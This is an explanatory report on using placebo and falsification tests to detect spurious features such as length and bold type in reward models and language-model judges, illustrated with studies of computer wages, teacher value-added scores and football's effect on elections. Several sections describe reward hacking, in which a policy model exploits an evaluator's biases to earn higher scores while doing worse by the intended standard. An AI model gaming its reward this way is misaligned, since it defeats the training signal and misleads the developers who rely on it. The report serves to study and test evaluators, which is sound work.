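# Placebo and falsification tests for spurious features in reward models and AI evaluators

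## Reward models, judges and the features they should ignore

Developers of language models use other models to grade their output. A chatbot in training, for example, writes more answers than people could read, so a second model scores them and the chatbot learns from the scores. This report calls all such automated scorers *evaluators*. An evaluator should respond to the quality of an answer, but in practice evaluators also respond to length, bold type or a confident tone. Researchers call such a property a *spurious feature* when it changes the score but has no bearing on quality. One way to detect spurious features is a placebo test, in which the tester changes something that should not matter and checks whether the score changes. The logic of these tests comes from econometrics, epidemiology and political science.

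### Three kinds of evaluator

A *reward model* takes in a prompt and one answer and returns one number. Developers usually build one from a language model that already follows instructions, keeping the part that turns text into an internal vector and adding a small final layer that turns the vector into a score (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*). A reward model usually outputs no explanation for its score, and its criteria come entirely from its training data, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out.

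A *preference model* takes a prompt and two answers together and outputs which answer is better. Some predict one answer's advantage over the other directly, without scoring each separately, as Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Others are language models that take both answers and then generate a label for the better one, as in *GRAM* (2025).

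A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade answers. It needs no special training. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) distinguishes three formats, in which the judge rates a single answer on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10 (pointwise), chooses between two answers (pairwise) or ranks a whole set (listwise). Because each prompt supplies the criteria, one judge can serve many tasks. However, according to *JudgeStealer*, its verdicts may shift with the wording of the instructions, the order of the answers and the randomness of sampling.

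These kinds overlap. Generative reward models, one of the families that *RightDiff* (2026) compares, write out a judgement in prose before giving a verdict, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the prompted judge as the most common generative reward model. For a tester, the practical difference is the output. A model that scores single answers gives two numbers to compare, whereas a pairwise evaluator may give only a choice.

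Evaluators matter most in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The evaluator is usually a reward model, but it can also be a judge. *RightDiff*, for example, includes a policy trained on ratings from a prompted GPT-4o. Best-of-N selection uses an evaluator without further training. The policy writes N answers to one prompt, and the evaluator picks the best. *RM-Bench* (2024) describes this strategy as mainly a tool for code and mathematics. Judges also replace human graders on benchmarks of open-ended work, which has no answer key.

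### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. The training data for a reward model therefore consist of comparisons: a prompt, the answer an annotator preferred and the answer the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to scores. For a prompt x and answers A and B,

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))),

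where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.3 and B scores 1.2. The difference is 0.1, e^−0.1 is about 0.905, and 1/1.905 is about 0.525. The model expects annotators to choose A 52.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences count, adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves each predicted probability unchanged. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the absolute value of a reward has no probabilistic meaning of its own. A score of 1.3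 cannot show that an evaluator has rewarded length unless there is a second score to compare it with.

### How length gets into the score

Length is the most familiar spurious feature. In 2024, researchers reported that learned rewards rose with length and that the resulting policies became wordy, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reward Bias Substitution*. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found length effects in all five reward models they examined, including the leader of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, but several of the newer models gave lower scores to wordy correct answers. Those models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds other spurious features: paragraph breaks, exclamation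 marks, bold text and words that the answer repeats from the question.

A reward model can learn to favor a spurious feature such as length without anyone intending it. An annotator might compare two explanations of compound interest, one clear and correct at 300 words and the other muddled at 120, and pick the first. The dataset then records that the first answer won, but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the label does not capture which dimensions decided the preference, so the model has to rely on statistical patterns across similar examples. If careful answers tend to be longer, length is one of those patterns, and it is far easier to detect than factual accuracy. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) argue in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* that content and length vary together in natural data, so comparisons between randomly sampled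 answers cannot isolate the effect of either.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at least in a simplified setting, training on more comparisons generally does not stop a reward model from relying on spurious features. The score in its analysis is a weighted sum of core features, which determine quality, and spurious features, which only correlate with it. A spurious feature can gain weight either because preferred answers have more of it on average, or because differences in it correlate with differences in quality, so that it receives some of the credit for quality.

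Their solution is easy to follow with one feature of each kind, quality and length, on scales where the average squared difference between the two answers in a pair is 1. The weight on length is then proportional to

(m_L − c·m_Q) / (1 − c²),

where m_L and m_Q are the average leads of preferred answers in length and in quality, and c is the average product of the two differences. The weight on quality has the same form with the roles swapped. Say that preferred answers lead by 0.5 in quality and 0.3 in length, and that c is 0.2. Length then gets about 45% as much weight as quality. The number of comparisons appears nowhere in the formula, so ten times as much data from the same source would leave the weight where it was.

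As an exception, the weight on length is zero when m_L equals c·m_Q, that is, when preferred answers are longer by exactly the amount that their quality predicts. Annotators who judged on quality alone, and whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, would produce this equality as long as score differences stayed small. A slight preference for length among annotators breaks it, and an aspect of quality that correlates with length but that the model cannot detect generally does too. Neither condition is unusual, so the result is more worrying in practice than the algebra alone suggests.

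The proof concerns direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model, though its loss has the same logistic form as a reward model's. *Tie Training Can Make DPO RLHF Trained AIs Generalize Better*, an informal account of the same work, adds an experiment on neural networks, where the algebra no longer holds exactly. When the test data reversed the spurious correlations, accuracy was around 25% whether training used 2,000 comparisons or 128,000.

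### What makes a feature spurious

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the quality that the evaluator should measure. Length, for example, is part of the task if a user asks for a fifty-word summary. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if it carries no further information about the expected true reward once the prompt and the answer's other features are known. Their definition applies to a particular distribution of answers, so a feature can be spurious in one collection and informative in another. They concede that length often carries some real information about quality, in which case their definition may classify it as relevant.

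In legal documents, length can be hard to separate from quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write documents at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks and asked practising attorneys to compare them. The better documents were almost always longer. When the researchers regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones, the attorneys' preference for the excellent documents fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers decline to call this length bias. A longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and regeneration may have changed more than the word count.

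Annotators' choices cannot settle the question either. Moya and colleagues allow that annotators may prefer longer answers of equal content, which is hard to reconcile with their formal analysis's assumption that human preferences stay the same when only spurious features change. If annotators do like length for its own sake, an evaluator should use length if it is meant to predict their choices, but not if it is meant to measure correctness. Anyone testing an evaluator therefore has to say first what it is meant to measure.

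With that fixed, the requirement is short. Two answers to the same prompt that are equally good, and that differ only in a spurious feature, should receive the same score:

r(x, y) = r(x, y′) whenever y and y′ differ only in the spurious feature.

Two versions of a response that differ only in a feature the evaluator should ignore form a *counterfactual pair*. A reward model should give both versions the same score. A pairwise evaluator should call a tie or give each version a one-half probability of being preferred.

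This is a weaker demand than requiring the score to have no relation to length. With CausalRM, Yupei Yang and colleagues aim for the stronger condition that the reward be statistically independent of the non-causal features. A perfect evaluator would violate that condition where longer answers are better on average. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring independence only once the question and the attributes that determine quality are given. Fein and colleagues' length experiments have a similar target, that length should make no difference when correctness is the same.

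### Why a high benchmark score is not enough

The standard check on an evaluator is a preference benchmark, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator ranks the better answer first. An evaluator can achieve high accuracy by relying on length alone. In the human comparisons of legal documents in *JudgmentBench*, a program that always chose the document with more words would have recovered the intended order 99.3% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the attorneys.

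A benchmark whose pairs contain the same correlations as the training data won't reveal that a model relies on them. Moya's group trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend hotels. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number tracked each hotel's true value almost perfectly. The group reports that accuracy was 92% on test data with the same correlation, 74% when the correlation was removed and 64% when it was reversed.

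An error in scoring also affects accuracy only if it changes the order of the answers. Suppose an evaluator is perfect except that it adds 0.1 to the score for every extra hundred words. On a benchmark where the better answer leads by 2 points, that bonus could reverse the order only if the worse answer were more than two thousand words longer. But in best-of-N selection among sixteen equally good answers, the same evaluator would always pick the longest, however small the bonus.

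Training can enlarge the error further. RLHF typically maximises the average score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which the policy's probability for each answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. With β at 0.02, the value they used in their own training runs, a lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by e^5, or about 148, although under the Bradley-Terry model the same lead means nearly a coin toss. That exact factor may not hold in practice, because real training stops short of the ideal and many pipelines rescale rewards. But training still pushes the policy towards answers that earn the bonus, and the policy can write answers unlike any on which the evaluator was right.

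Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy earns a higher score from an imperfect evaluator while doing worse by the standard that the evaluator approximates. A reward model's benchmark accuracy has not reliably predicted the results of training with it. In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among the top reward models at the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), found that its own scores were a strong signal for best-of-N selection, but it describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

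A placebo test changes something about an answer that has no bearing on its quality and checks whether the evaluator's score stays the same. An accuracy figure doesn't show, for example, how the evaluator would have scored the same answer if only its length had been different.

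## How a placebo test works and when it is informative

Placebo tests come from fields in which researchers often cannot run experiments. Before Ukraine's 2014 election, for example, transmitters in southwest Russia broadcast pro-Russian news across the border. In a 2018 study, Peisakhin and Rozenas found that Ukrainian precincts with better reception of this news voted more for pro-Russian parties. The news may have changed votes, but reception could also have been better in places that leaned towards Russia anyway. The researchers therefore looked at reception of Russian sports channels. Sports programmes should not win votes for a party, so a link between sports reception and pro-Russian voting would have suggested that the places differed in some other way. They found no such link, which made the result for news more believable.

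This study is the main example in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023), which presents a general theory of such tests. The name comes from medicine, where a placebo is an inert treatment. The paper defines a placebo test as a check for an association that is more likely to appear if a study's assumptions are false than if they are true. The test *fails* if the association appears and *passes* if it doesn't. Eggers et al. found no article in seven leading political science journals that mentioned a placebo test before 2009, and more than 50 in 2021 alone. They also report a widespread perception, based on informal conversations, that most of these tests are dubious evidence.

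### How much a pass or a failure is worth

The value of a test depends on two probabilities. Its *size*, p₀, is the probability that it fails when the assumption holds. Its *power*, p₁, is the probability that it fails when the assumption is false in some specified way. If a researcher runs n tests and x of them fail, Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × [p₀^x (1 − p₀)^(n − x)] / [p₁^x (1 − p₁)^(n − x)],

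where the odds are the probability that the assumption holds divided by the probability that it is false. For simplicity, the formula gives every test the same size and power and treats the results as independent.

With a single test, a pass multiplies the odds by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁), and a failure multiplies them by p₀/p₁. Researchers usually set the size at 0.05, which leaves power to decide how much they learn:

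| Power | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.06 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 18 |

Someone who gave the assumption a 50% chance of being true would raise that to about 51% after a pass at power 0.10, or to about 90% after a pass at power 0.90. When power equals size, the result carries no information, so Eggers and colleagues require power to exceed size for a test to be informative.

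Power depends partly on precision. In a standard two-sided test, a bias of about two-thirds of a standard error gives power of 0.10, and a bias of about 3.2 standard errors gives power of 0.90. Passing a test with a small sample can therefore be almost uninformative. Researchers rarely know the exact power because it depends on how the assumption fails. Eggers and colleagues recommend using the formula more to guide reasoning than to calculate a value.

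The formula also helps with mixed results. If one of ten tests with size 0.05 and power 0.50 fails, the results still favour the assumption by about 32 to 1. With two failures they favour it by only 1.7 to 1, and with three they count against it by about 11 to 1. If a researcher left out those three failures and published only the seven passes, readers would calculate odds of 89 to 1 in favour. Eggers and colleagues discuss this kind of selective reporting alongside "null-hacking", in which researchers adjust a placebo analysis until its result is no longer significant. They recommend registering placebo tests in advance. Even with full reporting, ten tests on the same data may pass or fail together, which would make them weaker evidence than ten independent tests.

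The interpretation of a placebo test also depends on how likely a flaw in the design was before the test. Eggers and colleagues imagine an experiment that assigns treatment by coin flip and produces unusually unbalanced groups. A weighted coin would make that imbalance more likely, but weighting a coin seems to be physically impossible, so it is still more reasonable to believe that the coin was fair and the imbalance arose by chance.

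A common mistake is to compare whether the two estimates are significant instead of comparing the estimates themselves. Gelman (2018) describes researchers who find a significant main effect and a non-significant placebo effect and conclude that the main analysis is fine. Suppose the main estimate is 0.30, the placebo estimate is 0.15 and each has a standard error of 0.10. Only the main estimate is significant at the 5% level. But the difference between them is 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the estimates are independent, so there is little evidence that the two effects differ. A bias as large as the placebo estimate could account for half of the main estimate.

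### No effect, but the same flaws

To see where power comes from, it helps to split an estimate into parts. Any estimate of an effect is the sum of the true effect, the bias of the method and sampling error:

estimate = δ + b + ε.

The researcher observes only the total. A placebo analysis has the same three parts, δₚ, bₚ and εₚ, but the researcher designs it so that the true effect δₚ is zero. This is the *no-effect assumption*. If it holds, a placebo estimate far from zero must come from bias or sampling error.

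In addition to the no-effect assumption, a placebo test requires that the placebo analysis should be biased if the main analysis is, and unbiased otherwise. In the Ukrainian study, Russia might have built its news transmitters where they would reach sympathetic voters. The sports signal could reveal this only if the same places also got better sports reception.

Each of these conditions can fail to hold. Researchers elsewhere have found that sports affect politics. If that were true in Ukraine, the sports test could fail even though the news analysis was sound, which would raise the test's size. At a size of 0.50 and power of 0.90, a failure divides the odds by only 1.8, compared with 18 at the usual size. The size would also rise if someone had chosen the sites of the sports transmitters strategically but not those of the news transmitters. If strategic siting affected only the news transmitters,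 the sports test would pass whether or not the main result was biased.

These requirements conflict because the researcher has to change the analysis enough to remove the effect, but each further change may also remove the flaw that the test should detect. Eggers and colleagues advise changing as little as possible, which also gives researchers less freedom to choose an analysis that passes.

A placebo test assumes that bias in either the main or the placebo analysis implies some bias in the other, but the two biases don't have to be equal. If they were equal, a researcher could subtract the placebo estimate from the main estimate to get the true effect, as in a simple difference-in-differences study. Because a placebo test makes only the weaker assumption, it can't correct the main estimate.

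### Three ways to build the test

Researchers can change the outcome, the treatment or the population, and Peisakhin and Rozenas did all three.

For a *placebo outcome*, the researchers replaced votes with the share of Russian speakers in each precinct. The broadcasts could not have affected that share, because it predated them. If signal quality had been related to it after controlling for distance to Russia and for county or district, signal quality would probably have been related to Russian sympathies too. They could instead have controlled for the share of Russian speakers, but leaving it out gave them evidence on whether the other controls were enough.

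A placebo outcome that comes after the treatment needs more defence, because the treatment could affect it. For example, a study of the American assault weapons ban and murders in Mexico used suicides and accidental deaths as placebo outcomes, but Eggers and colleagues point out that a weapons ban could in principle affect suicides.

The sports signal was a *placebo treatment*. With a placebo treatment, it usually makes sense to hold the actual treatment constant, which here is the news signal. For instance, a precinct on a hill might receive both signals well. If the news did change votes, sports reception would then be associated with votes even if the main analysis was unbiased.

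The researchers' *placebo population* was Ukrainians who had satellite television and did not rely on the transmitters. Signal quality should not have affected what these people watched, so it should have been unrelated to their support for Russia, and it was. But satellite owners may be richer and more mobile than other viewers, so any source of bias in the main analysis might be weaker among them. In another study, Chen examined whether disaster aid increased turnout in the November 2004 American election. He repeated the comparison among households that applied for aid after the election, too late for the aid to affect whether they voted.

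### Bias and standard errors

Most placebo tests look for bias, meaning that a method is wrong on average. A method can also be right on average but have standard errors that are too small, so it finds significant effects in noise more often than it should. A single placebo analysis can't show this very well, since even a sound method fails 5% of the time. The researcher has to run many analyses and count how often the method fails.

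Regression discontinuity studies, for example, compare cases just above and just below a threshold, such as students on either side of the exam mark that earns a scholarship. Researchers often repeat the analysis at fake thresholds where nothing changes. Eggers and colleagues argue that this is a weak test for the main worry, that people manipulate their position around the real threshold. Fake thresholds are better for estimating how often the procedure reports a jump where none exists, but this takes more than a handful of them. Fowler and Hall counted false positives in this way when they challenged a claim that shark attacks had reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote.

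### Pencils and wages

One of the best-known placebo tests concerns the wages of workers who use computers. In the 1990s, economists knew that these workers earned more, but not whether employers were paying for computer skills or giving computers to workers who already earned more. In *The returns to computer use revisited*, DiNardo and Pischke (1997) found that the wage gap between computer users and non-users in three large German surveys was very similar to the American one. They then applied the same method to other office tools and found large gaps for calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils.

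The pencil is a placebo treatment because almost everyone can use one, so employers have little reason to pay extra for the skill. But pencil use tends to go with office work, and office workers may earn more for many other reasons. If the method finds a large premium for pencils, we can't assume that its premium for computers is the effect of using them.

The result doesn't show that computers had no effect on wages, because a real return to computer skills could exist alongside the bias. People who used pencils at work were probably also more likely to use computers, so comparing wages by pencil use alone would pick up some of any real computer effect. Ten years later, Spitz-Oener (2007) wrote in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that research on computers and wages had effectively stopped after the pencil finding. That reaction was stronger than the test justified, because the test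 had discredited a way of measuring the effect and the size of the effect was still unknown.

### Teachers and height

A second case is closer to AI evaluation because the method being tested was also an automated evaluator. School districts score teachers with *value-added models*, which predict each pupil's test result from the previous year's result and the pupil's background. If a teacher's pupils do better than predicted on average, the model attributes the difference to the teacher. According to Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height*, these scores have influenced decisions about teachers' pay and retention.

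Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, applied these models to pupils' height, which teachers cannot plausibly affect. Their data included annual height measurements for more than 360,000 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils in New York City's public schools. In a standard model for fourth grade, the teacher effects had a standard deviation of 0.22 for height, compared with 0.29 for mathematics and 0.26 for English. Taken literally, the height estimate implies that a teacher one standard deviation above average made pupils about two-thirds of an inch taller.

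To find the cause, the researchers reassigned pupils to teachers at random 499 times and estimated the effects again. The standard deviation of the effects on height averaged only about 0.06, so teachers getting taller pupils by chance could not explain the result. Schools also didn't seem to sort pupils by height. In fourth grade, 65% of schools showed signs of grouping pupils by earlier mathematics results, but only 10% did for height, where chance alone would give about 5%. A teacher whose pupils grew unusually fast one year was also no more likely to have fast-growing pupils the next, whereas the effects on mathematics had a correlation of more than 0.5 between years.

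This pattern suggests that something affected whole classes in particular years. For example, if the person measuring one class let everyone keep their shoes on, the model would attribute the extra height to the teacher. The usual models have no separate term for such shared errors. Bitler and colleagues also used models that included one and counted only effects that lasted across years as teacher effects. In most versions, the estimated effect on height fell to zero. In the one exception for fourth grade, it was about as large as under random assignment. They could not rule out every kind of sorting, but shared classroom errors explain the results better.

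For mathematics, the same change reduced the fourth-grade figure from 0.29 to between 0.16 and 0.20 in models without school effects. The failed placebo test led to a smaller estimate, but most of the effect remained. Some of the reduction may reflect real teaching effects that varied from year to year, which the stricter models cannot capture.

### Negative controls in epidemiology

Epidemiologists call this kind of check a negative control. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) borrowed the term from laboratory science, where an experimenter repeats a procedure under conditions that should produce no result. The paper distinguishes exposure controls from outcome controls, which correspond to placebo treatments and placebo outcomes.

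Flu vaccination among older people is a standard example. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often during the flu season. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* recounts that researchers found virtually the same association before the season started, when the vaccine couldn't yet be preventing flu. Vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

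The epidemiological literature also contains warnings that apply to placebo tests in general. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* points out that a failed control may reflect measurement error or missing data rather than the difference in health the researcher was looking for. A pass may also hide two biases that cancel each other. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to state the source and expected direction of the bias before running the analysis.

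### Seven questions to ask of any placebo test

Eggers and colleagues end with a checklist. In simpler words, the questions are:

1. Which assumption does the test examine, and does it concern bias or standard errors?
2. In what ways might that assumption plausibly be false?
3. Has the researcher changed the outcome, the treatment or the population?
4. Why should the treatment have no effect after this change?
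5. Which features do the placebo analysis and the main analysis share, so that a flaw in one would appear in the other?
6. Could the placebo analysis have flaws that the main analysis lacks?
7. Is the test precise enough to detect the flaw?

The sixth question is the hardest for the study of teachers. School staff measured the pupils' heights, usually in physical education, so a class could share measurement errors unrelated to its test scores. Bitler and colleagues partly addressed this problem by finding a similar pattern in a national survey where trained assessors measured the children.

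### Testing the evaluator and testing the audit

The same reasoning applies to reward models and language-model judges. When a reward model scores two answers to one prompt, the difference between the scores is in effect an estimate of the difference in quality, and it has the familiar parts:

score difference = quality difference + bias + noise.

In a *placebo test of the evaluator*, the tester changes an irrelevant feature of an answer to see whether the score changes. The change is the treatment, the score is the outcome, and the prompts and answers in the sample are the population. The no-effect assumption is that the change leaves the answer's quality the same, even if it moves the score. If this holds, any consistent difference in score is a bias of the evaluator.

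A tester could take 500 answers to medical questions and use a simple program to bold the key terms without changing a word. If the reward model is meant to measure factual accuracy, both versions should get the same score, and an average increase of 0.3, well beyond what noise could produce, would be evidence against the model. The same increase would not be evidence of a flaw in a model meant to measure ease of reading, because bold type may help readers.

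An *audit* is the whole procedure for estimating what an evaluator responds to, including the inputs, the comparison and the statistics. An audit can report a bias that the evaluator doesn't have. In a *placebo test of the audit*, the auditor repeats the procedure in a setting where the feature cannot affect the score. The no-effect assumption here is about the score, so a reported effect counts against the audit rather than the evaluator.

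Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 answers, each to a different prompt, and finds that answers with numbered lists score 0.4 higher on average. The lists themselves may not cause the higher scores. Chatbots may use lists mostly for simple how-to questions, and the reward model may give high scores to any answer to such questions. Comparing scores across prompts is risky in any case, since only score differences within a prompt affect training.

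To check, the auditor obtains a second answer to every prompt, without a list, and repeats the comparison using the second answers' scores. The reward model scores each answer separately, so a list in the first answer can't affect the second answer's score. If the second answers to the "list" prompts also score 0.4 higher, the prompts explain the whole difference, and the audit has found no evidence of a preference for lists.

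That test changes the outcome. The auditor could also change the treatment or the population, and each version can reveal a different flaw:

| What changes | Placebo version | Why there can be no effect | Flaw it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The score of a second answer without a list | The evaluator scores each answer separately | Lists appear on prompts that get high scores anyway |
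| Treatment | A random label on half the prompts, redrawn many times | The evaluator never sees the label | Standard errors that are too small |
| Population | A reward model that receives answers with the list formatting removed | The formatting never reaches the evaluator | Answers with lists also differ in content or come from easier prompts |

The placebo must share the flaw to detect it. The random label, for example, is unrelated to how easy a prompt is, so an audit that confuses the effect of lists with the effect of easy prompts would pass that test however many times the auditor redrew the label.

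A single unexpected change in score can come from a fault in either the evaluator or the audit. Suppose the tester asks a language model to add the bold type, and the edited medical answers score 0.3 higher. The reward model may be rewarding bold. But the language model may also have improved the wording while editing, in which case the audit is at fault, because the two versions differ in more than one feature. If each fault had a 90% chance of producing such an increase, then by Bayes' rule the result doesn't change the odds between them, so the tester knows that something is wrong but is no closer to knowing which fault is responsible.

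If the developers remove all formatting before the reward model receives an answer, the bold type can't have raised the scores, so the error must be in the audit. Otherwise, the tester can remove the bold type from the edited answers and score them again. If they still score 0.3 higher than the originals, the wording caused the increase. If their scores fall to the originals' level, the bold type caused it, and the reward model is at fault as long as bold type has no bearing on the quality the model should measure.

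A pass can be just as ambiguous. If the language model made the wording slightly worse while adding the bold type, the penalty for the wording could cancel the bonus for the bold type. The tester would see no change in the score, even though the reward model was biased and the audit was flawed.

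## The dispute over whether irrelevant events sway voters

Voters judge a government from incomplete information, much as a reward model scores an answer, and political scientists have long asked whether events unrelated to the government's performance affect that judgement. The dispute centres on two findings, that incumbents gain votes when the local football team wins and that shark attacks reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote in 1916. Other researchers have challenged both, and many of their arguments apply to any claim that an evaluator is biased.

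### Football wins and incumbents

Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010), in *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*, studied American college football because governments don't affect who wins a game. Earlier studies had looked at droughts, oil prices and shark attacks, but a government can prepare for those or help people afterwards. A win puts fans in a good mood, and the researchers expected that mood to make them view whoever was in office more favorably.

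Their working paper, *Do Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Decisions?*, covers elections for president, senator and governor from 1964 to 2006 in the home counties of 62 teams. It compares the incumbent party's share of the vote after wins and after losses, controlling for the party's previous share, the office and the county's demographics. Some versions also compare each county only with its own average, so the result can't come from counties that always have strong teams and always favour incumbents. The incumbent party's share was about 1 percentage point higher after a win on the last weekend before the election, and about 1.2 points higher after a win a week earlier.

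Because good teams win more often, the researchers used betting odds to isolate the unpredictable part of each result. A team that bookmakers favour by x points wins with a probability of about Φ(x/13.89), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A team favoured by 20 points has a 92.5% chance, so a win is 0.075 games more than expected and a loss is 0.925 fewer. The researchers added up these surprises over the two games before each election and found that one unexpected win was worth 1.61 percentage points of the vote to the incumbent party. This figure, which appears in the published abstract, rests on about half the sample because the odds went back only to 1985.

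In this report's terms, the voters are the evaluator, and a football win is a placebo test of them. The researchers also ran a placebo test of the audit itself, using games played after the election, which could not have changed the vote. The estimated effects of games one and two weeks after the election were close to zero.

That result is good evidence against bias, but it does little to rule out chance. Suppose teams happened to win just before elections in counties that were moving towards the incumbent for other reasons. The results of games after the election would have been independent of that coincidence, so the placebo test would probably have passed anyway.

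Healy and colleagues also surveyed 3,064 people during the 2009 college basketball tournament, in areas whose teams had reached the last sixteen. Unexpected wins raised approval of President Obama. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010), the wins had no such effect in a group that read an article listing the teams' results before rating him. The researchers concluded that people who notice why they are in a good mood can keep that mood from affecting their political judgement.

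### What else should be true if the effect is real?

Fowler and Montagnes reassessed the football finding in 2015. They later explained, in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, that they found the design compelling and had no reason to suspect bias. They worried that the finding was due to chance, because the effect seemed unlikely beforehand, the study had low power, and a null result would probably have gone unpublished.

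Bayes' rule shows why the first two points matter. If a political scientist gave the effect a 5% chance of being real, a significant result from a test with power 0.30 and size 0.05 would multiply the odds by six, raising the probability to only about 24%. If journals publish only the significant results, readers should be even more cautious.

Fowler and Montagnes could not rerun fifty years of football and elections, so they worked out what else should be true if wins really helped incumbents. The table combines their account with an Associated Press report, *Football doesn't affect voting patterns* (2015). The last column shows what each prediction assumes about voters.

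| If wins help incumbents, the effect should be | Result | What voters would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger where people care more about college football | Not stronger, with Facebook "likes" as the measure of interest | Enjoy a win |
| Stronger in the team's home county than elsewhere in the state | Not stronger | Care more about a nearby team |
| Present for each incumbent party when a county votes in several races with different incumbents | Absent | Know which party holds each office |
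| Stronger when the incumbent is running again | Not stronger | Notice whether the incumbent is on the ballot |
| Present for professional football too | Absent | Enjoy a win |

Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2015) objected in their reply, *Determining false-positives requires considering the totality of evidence*, that all these tests "rely on voters being decidedly more capable" than research suggests. Malhotra told the Associated Press that the new analyses showed only that the effect doesn't occur in every circumstance.

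This objection is reasonable for the two tests that involve knowledge of politics, since a cheerful voter might favour the party in power without knowing whether the senator is retiring. The objection is much weaker for the tests based on interest in football and on professional games, which assume only that fans like to win. In a 2008 poll that the working paper cites, 30% of respondents named professional football as their favourite sport and 12% named college football. If college wins improve voters' mood enough to change votes, professional wins should too.

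The evidence on fans' interest is also more mixed than the table suggests. Healy and colleagues measured interest by attendance and found an effect of about 2.4 points for the twenty best-attended teams and 0.6 for the others. Neither attendance nor Facebook likes can settle the question, because stadium size limits attendance, and likes are a recent and rough measure for a study that goes back to 1964.

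Most tests of this kind also have low statistical power. In the working paper, the average effect of a win was about 1.1 points with a p-value of 0.004, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.4. If a researcher splits the counties into two equal halves, the standard error of the difference between them is about twice as large. Even if the effect were a full point stronger among keen fans, a test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. A single failed prediction is therefore weak evidence. Several failures are stronger evidence, although here they come from overlapping data.

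Healy and colleagues considered the betting odds their best defence against the charge that their result was a fluke. They argued that a fluke would require teams to have been both better over whole seasons and luckier just before elections, over many years, in places where incumbents did well. Fowler and Montagnes later answered that the estimates with and without the odds are not independent. Both use many of the same games and the same votes, so if chance inflated one, it probably inflated the other.

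### Old data and new data

In *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior*, Graham, Huber, Malhotra and Mo, two of whom had worked on the original study, ran preregistered replications of three studies: one of football, one of tornadoes, and one of droughts and floods. They concluded that each replicated well in some areas and poorly in others, and that they could have debunked any of the three by searching for unfavourable analyses afterwards.

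For football, they extended the data to 2016 and obtained betting odds for the whole period from 1980. The estimates became weaker, but most were still in the expected direction, and they considered the evidence broadly supportive. In *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022), Fowler objected that they had pooled the old data with the new and re-run specifications very similar to the originals. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing an analysis after they see its result, but it offers less protection when most of the data and the results of similar analyses are already public.

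Pooling matters because a combined estimate can stay significant even when the new data show no effect. Suppose a study of 1,000 observations finds an effect of 1.6 points with a standard error of 0.6, and a second team collects 400 more observations and finds an effect of exactly zero. The pooled estimate is then about 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.5, so it is still positive and significant. If the effect were real and the new data had matched the old, the estimate would have stayed at 1.6 and become more statistically significant.

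Fowler and Montagnes used simulations to make this comparison for the football data, and found that the results of Graham and colleagues were about what one would expect if the original finding was a fluke, and much weaker than if it was real. In the new data alone, most of the estimates went in the wrong direction. Fowler and Montagnes could reject an effect as large as the original one, though a smaller effect remains possible.

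In a rejoinder, *How should we think about replicating observational studies?*, Graham and colleagues agreed that the evidence was weaker than earlier research had suggested, but said that Fowler and Montagnes overstated the case. They preferred to use all the available data and focus on the tests with the best theoretical motivation. They also disputed which years counted as new data. Fowler and Montagnes included only 2007 to 2016, but Graham and colleagues wanted to add 1980 to 1984 because the original study had no betting odds for those years.

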